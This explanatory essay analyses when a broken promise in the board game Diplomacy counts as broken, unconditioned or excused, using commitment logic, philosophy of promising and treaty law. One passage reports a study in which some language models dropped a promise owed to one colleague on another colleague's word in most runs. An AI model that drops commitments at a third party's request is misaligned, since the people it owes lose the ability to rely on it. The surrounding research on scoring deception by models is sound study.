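# Unstated conditions and changed circumstances as excuses for broken promises in Diplomacy

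## Promises in Diplomacy and how they are checked against orders

Diplomacy is a board game of war and negotiation for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer invented it in the United States and completed it in 1954. Each player takes one great power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey). Players go by the names of their powers, so "France" below means the person or program playing France. In *AI Diplomacy*, which the online publication Every launched in June 2025, language models play all seven powers, and each may send up to five messages before the models write their moves.

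Diplomacy players constantly make promises and break many of them. A player who has broken a promise will often say that it depended on an alliance lasting, the board staying roughly as it was, or a third player keeping faith, even though the original message stated no such condition. This may be a fair explanation or a cover story, and the record of messages and moves can look the same either way.

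### The rules that matter for promises

The board has 34 supply centers, which are provinces marked with a star. A power may keep one army or fleet for each center it controls, and it wins by controlling 18. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current rulebook, divides the game year into two turns, spring and fall. Each turn opens with negotiation, when players talk in small groups and may say anything, including lies. They may put agreements in writing, but no agreement, spoken or written, is binding. Players then secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time, so nobody can wait to see whether a partner keeps a promise before deciding whether to keep their own. One round of negotiation and orders makes up a movement phase.

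All units have the same strength, and a province can hold only one. A lone attacker therefore fails against a lone defender, and if two lone units try to enter the same empty province, neither gets in. Support breaks these ties. A unit gives up its own move to lend its strength to another unit, which may belong to another player. The supporting unit must be able to move into the contested province, and its order must match the move the other unit actually makes. An attack on the supporting unit from any province other than the contested one cuts the support, even if the attack fails.

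Two units beat one, so a player can rarely advance against a neighbor without help, and much of the talk is about who will support whom. Another common bargain is the demilitarized zone, a set of provinces that two neighbors agree to keep out of. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975) gives the example of Germany and Russia neutralizing Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea, and ranks such pacts among the best alliances in the game. They tend to last because the provinces usually have no supply centers, so a player who breaks the pact by surprise captures nothing on the first move and the victim has time to respond.

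A stab is an attack on a player who had reason to think the attacker was a friend. Because supply centers change hands only after the fall turn, Calhamer writes, players usually stab in the fall if they can take a center at once, and in the spring if the first capture takes two moves. The rules don't enforce alliances, but he explains that players still make them because there is some likelihood that partners will keep them, and because a player with no alliances makes the others suspicious and invites a pre-emptive attack.

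### From a message to a checkable promise

In this report, a promise is a message in which a player says they will or will not do something that others can later check against the orders. The promisor makes the promise and the promisee receives it. "We should stick together" does not qualify. The rulebook contains a clear example of a promise. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. Relying on the promise, Germany has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin, and neither can move.

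Checking a promise like that takes four pieces of information: who will act, with which unit, doing what, and in which movement phase. Programmers who write Diplomacy bots have had to make all of this explicit. In DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010), a formal language for such bots, a French promise to support an English fleet from the North Sea into Belgium would rest on an order of this form:

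(FRA AMY PIC) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL

That is, the French army in Picardy supports the English fleet's move from the North Sea to Belgium. The language has levels of increasing difficulty. Proposals about orders enter at level 20, discussion of future turns only at level 90, and conditional ("if") sentences at level 100.

Promises of restraint need the same care. *Coding Press*, a page on the negotiating rules of the bot Albert, lists what counts as breaching a demilitarized zone: moving a unit into it, retreating into it, building there, or supporting someone else's unit into it. Albert also treats any breach as an act of war that cancels all other agreements. Every promise Albert makes carries this condition, but a partner can learn of it by reading the published page.

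Human players are much less explicit. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had annotators translate 8,878 messages from human games into a formal notation for meaning. About half (4,412) contained nothing about moves. Of the remaining 4,466, only 598 (about 13%) included all the information needed for the translation. Another 3,306 left out details such as a unit's type, location or nationality, and 562 expressed agreement without repeating what the sender was agreeing to. The annotators filled the gaps using the sender's name, the season and the board position.

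Reading a Diplomacy promise means filling in details that nobody wrote. If France promises support and only its army in Picardy could give it, adding "the army in Picardy" to the promise is hardly controversial. Adding a condition in the same way, such as "provided that Germany leaves me alone", is more controversial.

Once the gaps are filled, Wongkamjan and colleagues check the promise against the final orders. Let $a$ be the action that player $i$ promised to player $j$, and let $A$ be the set of orders that $i$ finally submits. The promise is broken exactly when $a \notin A$, regardless of why $i$ changed the order. In their example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, but moves to Denmark instead to defend against France, without telling England. They count this as a broken commitment, and even as deception in a broad sense, because England may have acted on the agreement.

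The test compares a promise with the promisor's orders, regardless of their results. A promisor whose support an enemy cuts has still written the promised order, and DAIDE has separate codes for an order that succeeded and a support order that an attack cut. The orders must also come from the phase the promise was about. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a study of language models playing the game, one judge model identifies a promise and a second compares it with the next set of orders. This works for "I will support you this turn" but works poorly for a promise made in the spring about the fall.

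### Debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs deal with one another, have a compact notation for promises. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) introduced it, borrowing the language of loans to call the promisor the debtor and the promisee the creditor. Singh's version also included a context group, whose norms govern the commitment and which acts as a court of appeal when debtor and creditor disagree. Nobody fills that role in Diplomacy, where a gamemaster may rule on orders but the rules don't make promises enforceable.

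Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, built the "if" into the notation. In the form that Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, use, a commitment is

$$C(x, y, r, u)$$

and means that debtor $x$ is committed to creditor $y$ that if the antecedent $r$ holds, the consequent $u$ will hold too. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, who apply the notation to chatbots, add a time window within which the debtor must act. For a Diplomacy promise the window is a movement phase.

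A commitment can end in four ways that matter here.

- **Kept.** The consequent comes about. Chopra and Singh use the term "discharged", and they allow for a debtor who delivers even though the antecedent never held.
- **Broken.** The antecedent holds, but the consequent has not come about and never will. Their term is "violated".
- **Never triggered.** The antecedent does not hold and never will, so the debtor owes nothing. Their term is "expired".
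- **Released.** The creditor gives up the claim. For Singh this is neither success nor failure, though it "lets the debtor off the hook".

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) hold in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that only the person owed a promise, or someone authorized by that person or the governing policy, can cancel it, regardless of rank. This rule should be applied strictly in a game with seven players, so Germany cannot release France from a promise to England. Language models do not reliably follow the rule. In a simulated office chat where no policy settled who could cancel, two of the six models tested dropped a promise to one colleague on another colleague's direct word, in 83% and 89% of runs.

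*Tosca* (2017), a paper on protocols for trade between programs, gives an example that distinguishes a broken commitment from one that was never triggered. A merchant who quotes a price is committed to shipping the goods if the customer pays within ten units of time. If the customer does not pay by then, the commitment expires. If the customer pays in time and the merchant does not ship within five units of the payment, the merchant has violated the commitment. The merchant ships nothing in either case, so whether the commitment was broken depends on whether the customer paid in time.

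An unconditional promise is the special case in which $r$ is "true". Its antecedent holds from the start, so the promisor can only keep it, break it or obtain a release. Under another of Singh's rules, a commitment with a weaker antecedent entails the same commitment with any stronger one. $C(x, y, \text{true}, u)$ therefore entails $C(x, y, r, u)$ for any $r$, but the reverse inference fails. A promisor who later claims that there was a condition $r$ is thus claiming to have owed the promisee less than the words alone suggested.

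The antecedent also determines whether a promisor can back out openly without violating the commitment. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) treats cancelling as termination if the antecedent is still unmet, and as a violation once it holds. The antecedent of an unconditional promise always holds, so under this scheme cancelling one is a violation even if the promisor gives polite, timely warning.

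### France, England and Belgium

In spring 1902, France tells England, "In the fall I will support your fleet from the North Sea into Belgium." France does not mention its ally Germany. The French army in Picardy, next to Belgium, would give the support.

Then the players reveal their spring orders, and a German army has moved into Burgundy. Burgundy is not a supply center, so Germany has captured nothing yet. But it borders Paris, which is a supply center and one of only three places where France can build new units. Paris is empty, and if the German army moves there in the fall turn, Germany captures it. France cannot build a unit there in time to stop this, because builds come only after the fall turn. The army in Picardy is the only French unit that can reach Paris.

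France could order its one army to move to Paris or to support England's fleet into Belgium. If the army moved to Paris, it would at worst collide with the German army; neither would enter, and Paris would stay French. England's fleet would then have no French support, and any single unit defending Belgium or also moving there would stop it. If the army supported England instead, Paris would be left open. The support might still fail, because Burgundy also borders Picardy and a German attack from Burgundy would cut it, in which case France would have kept its promise without helping England.

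There is still a round of negotiation before the fall orders. France can use it to give England notice that the support will not come, and England can use it to release France. Suppose England does not release France. In the notation, $u$ is the order for the unit in Picardy to support the English fleet into Belgium in fall 1902. It is less obvious what to write for $r$.

| What France's message meant | Does the antecedent hold in fall 1902? | France orders the support | France orders the army to Paris |
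|---|---|---|---|
| "I will support you" | Yes, there is none to fail | Kept | Broken |
| "I will support you if your fleet is still in the North Sea" | Yes, if England has left it there | Kept | Broken |
| "I will support you if no enemy unit is next to Paris" | No | Kept | Never triggered |

The difficulty lies in the last column. The message and the orders are the same in every row, but adding an unstated antecedent can turn a broken promise into one that never fell due, and the orders cannot show whether the addition is right. Not every addition helps France. The one in the second row changes nothing, because the condition it adds was met. But a promisor who can choose the antecedent after the event will choose one that was not met.

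France also has a second defense, which the notation cannot record. France could accept the first row, admit to breaking the promise, and plead Germany's attack as an excuse, a reason to blame France less or not at all. This plea, "I promised it, but look what happened," is easy to confuse with "I never promised that." Someone counting betrayals would record no broken promise if they accepted the denial, but would record a broken promise and a reason for it if they accepted the excuse.

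Either plea might also be a pretext. If France had decided in the spring to leave England's fleet without help, it could still send its army to Paris and cite the German army in Burgundy as the reason. Does sending the army to Paris break France's promise to England, and if so, does Germany's attack excuse it? What information would England, or a program that scores betrayals, need to distinguish an honest plea from a pretext?

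## When a promise carries a condition nobody stated

If France sends the army to Paris and England complains, France can deny that its promise covered the case or cite Germany's attack as an excuse. It could also argue that Paris mattered more than Belgium, or point to an earlier message in which England told it to look after Paris first.

Players often make several of these claims in one breath, but the claims lead to different verdicts.

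| France's claim | Did France owe the support? | Verdict | What France owes England afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise had a condition, which failed | No | Not broken | Nothing under the promise |
| France has an excuse | Yes | Broken | An apology, perhaps amends |
| Something more important outweighed the promise | Yes | Broken, perhaps rightly | An apology, perhaps amends |
| England gave up its claim | No | Not broken | Nothing under the promise |

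An excuse and an appeal to a weightier reason look alike because a player who offers either one admits breaking a promise. If France offers an excuse, it admits that it acted wrongly but disputes how much it is to blame, since most players in its position would have done the same. If it appeals to a weightier reason, it implies that it would be right to do the same again. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, treat a promise as creating a pro tanto obligation, meaning one that a stronger obligation can defeat. They also find that a promise-breaker sometimes owes more than an apology. A father who promised his children to give up tobacco, and then smoked at a party, still owes it to them not to smoke after that. By the same reasoning, if France says it broke its promise because it had to defend Paris, it may owe England another try at Belgium in the spring. France doesn't owe England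 another try if the promise depended on a condition that failed.

England decides whether to release the promisor, but a promisor in trouble may be tempted not to ask. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thinks probably everyone would agree that the promisee ought to grant release after a great change of circumstances, but he finds it hard to say how far the promisor is bound if the promisee refuses. Even if England ought to release the promisor, that doesn't mean it has. The cases that trouble Sidgwick most involve promisees who have died or can't be reached, whereas the promisor can send England a message.

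Philosophers have mixed these claims up too. The Roman Stoic Seneca, in *On Benefits*, says that any change since he made a promise leaves him free to reconsider and absolves him from it, which means he would no longer owe anything. A little later he compares himself to someone who owed a court appearance but whom the law excuses because a force they could not resist kept them away. The medieval theologian Aquinas, in *Lying*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, relies on Seneca and mixes up the same claims. He lists changed circumstances among the ways a promise-breaker might be excused, but then concludes that the promisor was never unfaithful, because the conditions of the promise no longer held, which would mean there was nothing to excuse.

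Principle F, from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, distinguishes most of the claims. Van Roojen quotes it in full in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*. In outline, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do X, knowing that B wants to be assured of this, and both understand what A is doing, then A must do X unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has some "special justification". Release is B's consent, and a weightier reason is a special justification. A condition, if there is one, limits what A led B to expect. The principle doesn't cover excuses, because it concerns what A must do and not how much to blame A for failing.

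### Where an unstated condition could come from

Suppose Turkey makes a vaguer promise than France's. It is allied with Russia against Austria, and it tells Russia, "I won't attack you." Russia sends its southern units west and leaves Sevastopol, one of its home supply centers, empty. A year later a Turkish fleet sails in from the Black Sea. Turkey says the promise had a condition that had failed. If the promise did have that condition, the three main candidates for its source are what Turkey had in mind, what both players took for granted, and what players of the game generally presume.

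The unstated condition may be one the promisor had in mind all along. Turkey, for example, may always have meant to keep its promise to Russia only "as long as Austria is the bigger threat". Seneca's wise man does something similar. He begins everything with the saving clause "If nothing shall occur to the contrary", and so is never surprised when plans fail. This is a sensible habit for making plans, but a much less sensible rule for what one person owes another, because the other person, here Russia, cannot see the clause.

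In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in *The Interpretation of Treaties*, a chapter of his work on war and peace, that a promise needs some outward mark of its meaning because nobody can see acts of the mind. Otherwise people would escape their engagements by interpreting their own words. His example is the Locrians, who promised to keep an agreement as long as they stood on that soil and bore those heads on their shoulders. They had put soil in their shoes and heads of garlic on their shoulders, and afterwards they threw both away. If a promisor's private thoughts determined what a promise meant, the Locrians would have kept theirs, because they really did have those conditions in mind.

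Riedener and Schwind make the same point with a tamer case. Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub, secretly hoping to befriend the bartender, but the bartender calls in sick. Alice still has to turn up, because her private motive was not part of what she told Brandon.

Whether a promise was a lie depends on what the promisor intended. Aquinas holds that a person who promises something while intending to do it isn't lying, whatever happens later. So Turkey's private reservation might show that it spoke honestly, but can't show that Russia should have expected the fleet.

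Sidgwick holds that a promisor must do what both sides understood the promise to require, which can include things neither side said. A condition counts only if Russia had it in mind as well as Turkey.

English contract law has a test for whether an agreement contains an unstated term. In Shirlaw v Southern Foundries (1939), a company had appointed Shirlaw managing director for ten years, but new owners removed him as a director, a position he needed to remain managing director. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the contract contained an unwritten term against doing that. Lord Justice MacKinnon proposed imagining an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest writing the term in. If both parties would have silenced him with "Oh, of course!", the term was already part of the contract.

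Imagine the bystander leaning over while Turkey and Russia talk.

- "Does that hold even if Russia attacks you first?" Both would say of course not.
- "Does it hold even if Russia leaves Sevastopol empty?" Turkey might hesitate. Russia would say that this was the whole point of asking.
- "Does it hold after Austria is gone?" Here the answers could easily differ, and then there is no shared condition, only two players who each assumed something.

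The bystander has to ask both players the question when the promise is made. A year later, with a fleet in the Black Sea, Turkey will call conditions obvious that it wouldn't have called obvious at the time.

Many promises come with a reason, which is good evidence of what both sides took for granted. If Turkey had said, "I won't attack you, because we both need every unit against Austria," Russia would have little reason to be surprised when the promise lapsed along with the Austrian threat. Riedener and Schwind go further, arguing that the reason a promisor communicates, openly or through context, determines what the promisor owes, and that the obligation ends when that reason no longer holds. If Leo promises Karen a model ship because she shares his passion for them, he doesn't have to give it to her once she has lost interest, sold her collection and wants the ship for kindling.

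That is probably too generous for Diplomacy. Pulsipher, in *The Art of Negotiation in Diplomacy*, tells players never to propose an alliance without explaining at length why it serves both sides, how the attack will work and how they will divide the spoils. A player who follows this advice gives several reasons with every promise. If each reason were also a condition, almost any promise would soon lapse, and a player could offer a reason early in order to use it as an excuse later. Older writers are stricter. Sidgwick distinguishes a promise that both sides understood to depend on a statement being true from one merely made because of the statement, which may still be quite unconditional. Grotius would let a promise lapse with its reason only if that was the "sole and effectual reason" for making it. Turkey's promise had other uses, such as freeing its own units from guarding the Russian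 border.

If two players never thought about a question, they had no shared understanding of it. In that case, Sidgwick turns to custom and asks what an average person in the promisee's place would normally expect. Anyone may reject the customary understanding but has to say so, and a player who departs from it without notice should bear any resulting loss. So if Diplomacy players generally took "I won't attack you" to last only until a common enemy fell, Russia would have had to ask for a longer commitment.

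Diplomacy players have no single custom. Pulsipher warns that strangers playing face to face may regard as cheating what someone else thinks commonplace. Their aims differ too. Players he calls "drawers" think a shared draw is the next best thing to winning, while "placers" would rather come second to a winner than draw. Two drawers might expect an alliance to last until the game ends, but a drawer allied with a placer shouldn't. Sidgwick admits that his method fails where custom is "ambiguous or shifting". He also describes how a form of words can gradually become a mere formality as more people take it lightly. When that process is complete, people may rely on the looser meaning. While it is only half complete, as it roughly has been in Diplomacy for decades, some still take the words strictly, and conscientious people disagree about what the promisor owes.

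Whether a promise carries an unstated condition therefore depends mostly on what both players understood. A condition that only the promisor had in mind doesn't count, and custom can supply one only where players broadly agree on it. They do seem to agree that nobody has to stay passive while an ally attacks them.

### Ranking the conditions players invoke

When judging whether a promise carried an unstated condition, it helps to ask whether the promisee would have said "of course" if the condition had been mentioned, and how much of the promise would be left with the condition added.

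The strongest unstated condition is that the other side also keeps its word. Turkey promised not to attack on the understanding that Russia wouldn't either, and that promise is still worth having even if it holds only while Russia is peaceful. A Russian attack frees Turkey to fight Russia, but it is much less clear that a late Russian support order in the Balkans does.

Because orders are secret, Turkey may also attack out of fear that Russia is about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the seventeenth-century political philosopher Thomas Hobbes on this problem. Where no power can enforce agreements, Hobbes allows reasonable suspicion to void them, but only if it comes from "some new fact" or other sign that arose after the agreement. A Russian army moving into Armenia, on Turkey's border, might be such a sign, but a general distrust of Russians would not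 be, since Turkey already had it when it made the promise.

A promise may carry the unstated condition that the promisor's survival is not at stake. Few players would promise to let themselves be eliminated, and few promisees would think they had. Grotius says that a sovereign who promised to help an ally will in equity be excused if he needs all his strength at home against danger or attack, but that a "trivial or imaginary" harm is not enough. This condition fits promises of help, like France's to England, better than promises of peace, because a player can rarely save itself by attacking a peaceful ally.

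An unstated condition has to be narrow to be credible. Losing Paris would hurt France, but a power with other centers stays in the game. If a bystander had asked in the spring of 1902 whether the support was off if a single German army came near Paris, England might well have answered that it needed to know now so that it could look for help elsewhere. Reading the condition into France's unqualified promise would mean deciding that question on England's behalf. The better view is that France broke its promise, though the threat to Paris may excuse it.

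**The alliance continues.** Whether this condition excuses Turkey depends on who can end the alliance. If Russia abandons it, Turkey's claim is close to the point about mutual performance. Turkey also has a decent case if the two had agreed to fight Austria together and Austria is gone. But Sharp's 1978 guide, *The Game of Diplomacy*, describes an alliance as a bond that lasts until one of the two countries breaks it. Under that description, Turkey's promise would mean "I won't attack you until I stop being your ally". Attacking Russia is the usual way to stop, so Turkey would be citing its own stab as the event that permitted it.

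**The board is roughly the same.** Seneca states this condition most strongly, saying that "any change" frees him. Taken literally, this would cancel every promise in Diplomacy that extends past the next set of orders, because the board changes every time players reveal their moves. Seneca's examples are milder than his rule. He will keep a promise to go out to supper in the cold, but not in the snow, and will attend a betrothal feast with indigestion, but not with a fever. He would stand bail for a friend, but not if it exposed him to an uncertain liability to the state. He doesn't insist on the exception for small promises, and would keep his word to an unworthy person to teach himself to be more careful.

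Those examples suggest a threshold, which is more reasonable, but Seneca doesn't say where it lies. Sidgwick complains that if promises are generally understood to bind only while circumstances stay substantially the same, the duty to keep them becomes much less definite. Grotius rejects this condition as a general rule and accepts it only where the continuation of existing circumstances was plainly the sole motive for the agreement. Modern treaty law also requires far more than a change in circumstances. In Diplomacy, the condition would also defeat the purpose of the promise. England wanted a promise in the spring about the fall because it expected the board to change in between, and if any sizeable change cancelled the promise, England would lose it when it was needed.

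**Keeping the promise still benefits the player who made it.** Some players hold that an ally should expect a promise to last only that long. This condition belongs at the bottom of the list, and strictly speaking it removes the promise rather than limiting it.

### A promise nobody could break

Let $u$ be France's order to support England into Belgium, and let $r$ be the condition "ordering the support still suits France, in France's own judgment, when orders are due". France breaks the commitment $C(\text{France}, \text{England}, r, u)$ only if $r$ is true and $u$ is not. But a player who writes the orders that suit them best will order the support exactly when $r$ is true:

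$$r \leftrightarrow u, \quad \text{so} \quad r \wedge \neg u \ \text{is impossible.}$$

If France orders the support, it has kept its promise. If it doesn't, the unstated condition was not met, so France was never obliged to give the support. France could break the promise only by writing orders it thought were bad.

Contract lawyers call a statement like "I will give you ten dollars if I feel like it" an illusory promise, because it is worded as a promise but leaves the speaker as free as before. If France says "I will support you unless my survival is at stake," that promise still commits it to something. The condition may excuse a good deal, but in many positions France is safe, and withholding support then plainly breaks its word.

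A promise can still be binding when the promisor judges whether its condition holds. If a buyer agrees to pay for a portrait only if satisfied with it, courts will usually require the buyer to judge it honestly. Similarly, while "unless I change my mind" commits France to nothing, "unless I think Paris is in danger" commits it to an honest judgment about Paris.

If "I will support you" means only "while it suits me," a player who stops supporting an ally hasn't broken a promise, but the statement was still a report of what the player intended at the time. Sidgwick compares someone who announces a plan to give up alcohol for a year with someone who pledges to do so. If they drink after a week, people may laugh at the first for inconsistency, but they blame the second as untrustworthy. An announcement can still be a lie. If France had already decided in the spring to leave England's fleet without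 help, it misreported its intention, and Aquinas would call that lying whether or not France had made a promise.

### Does every Diplomacy promise mean "while it suits me"?

A determined player can accept all this and say that it describes Diplomacy perfectly, and that the game has no real promises. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. The rules make no agreement binding, and they let players lie.
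2. Everyone at the table knows this when they give and receive promises.
3. A promise binds only in the sense in which both sides understood it.
4. Players who know that nothing binds a promisor can only understand a promise as "I will do this while it suits me".
5. So a player who drops a promise because it no longer suits them has not broken it.

The first two premises are true, and the third is Sidgwick's own principle. The argument depends on the fourth premise, which there is little reason to accept.

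This argument moves from the fact that nobody will enforce a promise to the claim that nobody has made one. Seneca says that no law binds people to keep their promises, yet he would still be indignant with someone who gave their word and broke it. Hobbes may seem to support the argument, since he thought words too weak to restrain ambition and greed without some power to compel performance. But he also held that whatever did not stop a person from promising should not count as an obstacle to performing. Every Diplomacy player knows before sending a message that promises won't be enforced, so by Hobbes's rule the lack of enforcement doesn't excuse breaking one.

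The argument can also be made from Scanlon's account, on which promissory obligations come from the expectations a promisor creates. If everyone expects to be lied to, then perhaps no Diplomacy promise obliges anyone, and a notorious stabber, whom nobody believes, would be especially free to break promises. This looks like the wrong result. Encarnacion (2024) raises a similar objection about promises in general in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, arguing that Scanlon's view wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and modifies the view to avoid this. In any case, Diplomacy players do form expectations. In the rulebook's example, Germany writes its orders around Russia's promise to leave Prussia.

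Those expectations need some basis. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, whom van Roojen discusses, think Scanlon's account is circular, because it says the promisee expects performance because the promisor is obliged to perform, but the promisor is obliged only because the promisee expects it. They break the circle by appealing to the general practice of keeping promises. Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can avoid the circle without appealing to that practice. Diplomacy players, at least, have some basis for their expectations, since they know each other's interests and often each other's records.

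Players' reputations are evidence against the claim that every promise includes the unstated condition "while it suits me". If every promise did, nobody could break one, so nobody could get a reputation for doing so. Yet Pulsipher reports that players learn over time to treat liars and backstabbers as enemies, and he advises finding out before the game how reliable each opponent is. Sharp is more sympathetic to the argument. He finds it odd that certain players get a reputation for being untrustworthy, given that the game requires everyone to be. But he closes his chapter by telling players to make no promises they cannot keep, which would be strange advice if promises could not be broken.

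Pulsipher also describes the rival school, which says that only mutual self-interest should decide whether a player keeps an agreement, and that a player should break an agreement that no longer serves them. Advice to break an agreement assumes that the agreement still holds. Pulsipher's reply also appeals to self-interest. Few people play only one game, so a reputation for reliability is useful, and "There is no altruism involved." His expert will still stab an ally when the stab can virtually destroy a country. The expert may well keep promises only for their long-term benefit, but that motive doesn't add a condition to the promises, just as repaying a loan purely to protect a credit rating doesn't add a clause about credit ratings to the loan.

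The strongest evidence against the fourth premise is that players who want a condition can state one, and good players do. The expert player Pulsipher describes agrees to an alliance "until 190x", or until a named country is gone or down to one supply center. Pulsipher says this keeps the expert from being forced to break one agreement or another. If agreements lapsed as soon as they became inconvenient, the expert wouldn't need this precaution.

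Sharp's example concerns Sweden, a neutral supply center that Russia usually expects to take in the fall of 1901. Germany and Russia typically have one unit each next to it, so Germany can keep Russia out by moving there too, though Germany gains nothing itself. A novice Germany just does this. Sharp's good Germany tells Russia in advance that it can have Sweden if it seems to be struggling in the south, but that Germany will have to block it for its own protection if Russia does well there. The condition is vague and Germany will judge whether it is met, but Russia knows about it before it matters and can plan around it. Sharp says a good Russia will accept that Germany controls whether it gets Sweden and will try to look as if it is in trouble.

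The determined player can still reply, correctly, that players leave conditions out because stating them would make an ally nervous. If Turkey had said "I won't attack you unless you leave Sevastopol empty", Russia would have kept a unit there. But Turkey left the condition out so that Russia would rely on a promise without it, and it can hardly claim afterwards that Russia understood the condition to apply. Silence is weaker evidence against a condition that is too obvious to mention, such as "unless you attack me first". The cases worth arguing about fall between these two, such as whether the alliance continues after Austria is eliminated, and a sentence from either player would have settled them.

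## Which changes on the board excuse a broken promise

If France's promise to England carried no unstated condition, France can still admit that it broke the promise and give the German army that arrived next to Paris as its excuse. But anyone who breaks a promise can point to some change on the board, so the excuse is weak without a test of which changes count.

International lawyers have the most developed test for when changed circumstances excuse a broken promise, because governments that break treaties also cite changed circumstances. The doctrine is called *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus", and Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains its modern form. Unlike Diplomacy players, governments draft treaties over months and can sometimes argue their case in court. Players can still turn the article's requirements into good questions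 about a board position, once it is clear that the position has changed.

### The board has to change before the orders are due

Nothing moves on the board while players negotiate and write their orders. Let $B_t$ be the position they look at during movement phase $t$, from the first message until the orders are due. A player who makes a promise in phase $s$ about the orders for phase $t$ makes it while looking at $B_s$, and writes the orders while looking at $B_t$. If the promise is about the current phase, then

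$$s = t, \quad \text{so} \quad B_s = B_t,$$

and the player can't plead a changed board. The plea is open only to a player whose promise spans at least one completed phase ($s < t$). France's spring promise about the fall does. So does a fall promise about the next spring, which retreats and builds can upset as well as moves.

The board does not change within a phase, so a player who breaks a promise made in the same phase can only have learned something new or changed its mind. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' example, Germany promised England that it would move to Sweden but, worried about French units, went to Denmark instead. If Germany made the promise in that same phase, the French units were already in place, though Germany may have noticed them late or someone may have warned it.

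New information can be a reason to reconsider a promise. Suppose France promises England support in the fall, with the German army already in Burgundy, and an hour later Russia warns that Germany means to take Paris. France then has good reason to think again, and to tell England so while messages are still open. But the warning is a poor reason to call the German army a change of circumstances, since France could already see that army when it promised the support.

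A player can also lose the excuse of changed circumstances by repeating the promise. Under Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can no longer rely on a change if, knowing the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or shows by its conduct that it accepts this. If France sees the German army arrive in Burgundy in the spring and tells England in the fall that the support is still coming, it has renewed the promise with the army already there. Anyone judging the excuse should therefore treat the promise as made when the player last confirmed it.

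### What Article 62 requires

The drafters of Article 62 put the rule negatively. A state may not use a fundamental change of circumstances to end a treaty unless it can meet all of these requirements:

- The circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The change radically transforms what remains to be done under the treaty.
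- The state pleading the change did not cause it by breaking the treaty, or another international obligation to a party to it.

The International Court of Justice (1973), which settles disputes between states, applied these requirements in a disagreement over fishing rights. In 1961 Britain had accepted a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland. In return, Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either side take a dispute about it to the Court. Ten years later Iceland announced a much wider zone, which became 50 miles, and Britain went to the Court. Iceland replied that changed circumstances had ended the 1961 agreement. The judges held, by fourteen votes to one, that they could hear the case.

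The other leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing risks to its environment and to Budapest's water supply, and in 1992 it declared the treaty over. The changes it relied on included political upheaval, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The judges accepted none of them as grounds for ending the treaty.

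The first requirement concerns what both parties based the agreement on. Iceland had wanted Britain to recognize its 12-mile zone, but by 1972 Britain was claiming 12 miles for itself, so the concession no longer seemed important. The International Court of Justice accepted that Iceland's motive might have disappeared. But both governments had also wanted a way to settle any further claims, and that purpose remained. Iceland had also already received its benefits under the agreement, and the judges thought it especially wrong to let a party take the benefits and then abandon what it had promised in return.

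A better offer does not meet this requirement. Suppose Russia promises Austria in the spring to support an Austrian army into Bulgaria in the fall, because Russia hopes to weaken Turkey. Turkey then offers Russia a generous peace. Russia no longer has its original motive, but Austria never agreed to anything on the assumption that Turkey would keep refusing Russia good terms. The Russian army can still give the support, and the support would still serve Austria's purpose, so the only change is in what Russia could gain by doing something else.

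The requirement of radical transformation is harder to apply. The International Court of Justice said in the Icelandic case that the change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". A heavier burden of the same kind isn't enough. Iceland had agreed to go to court over extensions of its fishing zone, and Britain was asking it to do exactly that. Hungary's argument about money also failed, because the Court found no evidence that profits would fall far enough to transform what the two states owed each other.

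Suppose the German army goes to Belgium in the spring instead of Burgundy. France's promised fall order is the same, but it would now help drive out an ally's army. France could fairly call that a different act from helping England into an empty province. England has a strong answer, though. A fleet that meets no opposition doesn't need support, so England wanted the promise in case somebody was in the way, and Germany was an obvious candidate. France's excuse works only if both players understood in the spring that France would not fight Germany.

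The excuse is stronger when the promisee is close to victory. Suppose Italy tells Turkey, "I'll support you into Vienna whenever you're ready," when Turkey has nine supply centers. Two years later Turkey has 17, and Vienna would be the eighteenth. The promised order is again the same on paper, but it would now win Turkey the game. In the Icelandic case, the International Court of Justice mentioned a traditional view that the changes that count are those that endanger a party's existence or vital development. Losing the game is about the closest equivalent in Diplomacy. Italy couldn't make this argument if Turkey had grown only to 12 centers, because Turkey would be more of a threat but the support order wouldn't lose Italy the game.

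The last requirement stops players from creating their own excuses. The International Court of Justice told Hungary that if the two countries could no longer operate the dams jointly, this was originally because Hungary had not done most of its share of the building. In Diplomacy, suppose France promises England the support into Belgium and an empty English Channel, but sails into the Channel in the spring. England responds by threatening Brest, and France says it can't give the support because it needs the army in Picardy at home. England's threat is a real change on the board, but France caused it by breaking its promise about the Channel.

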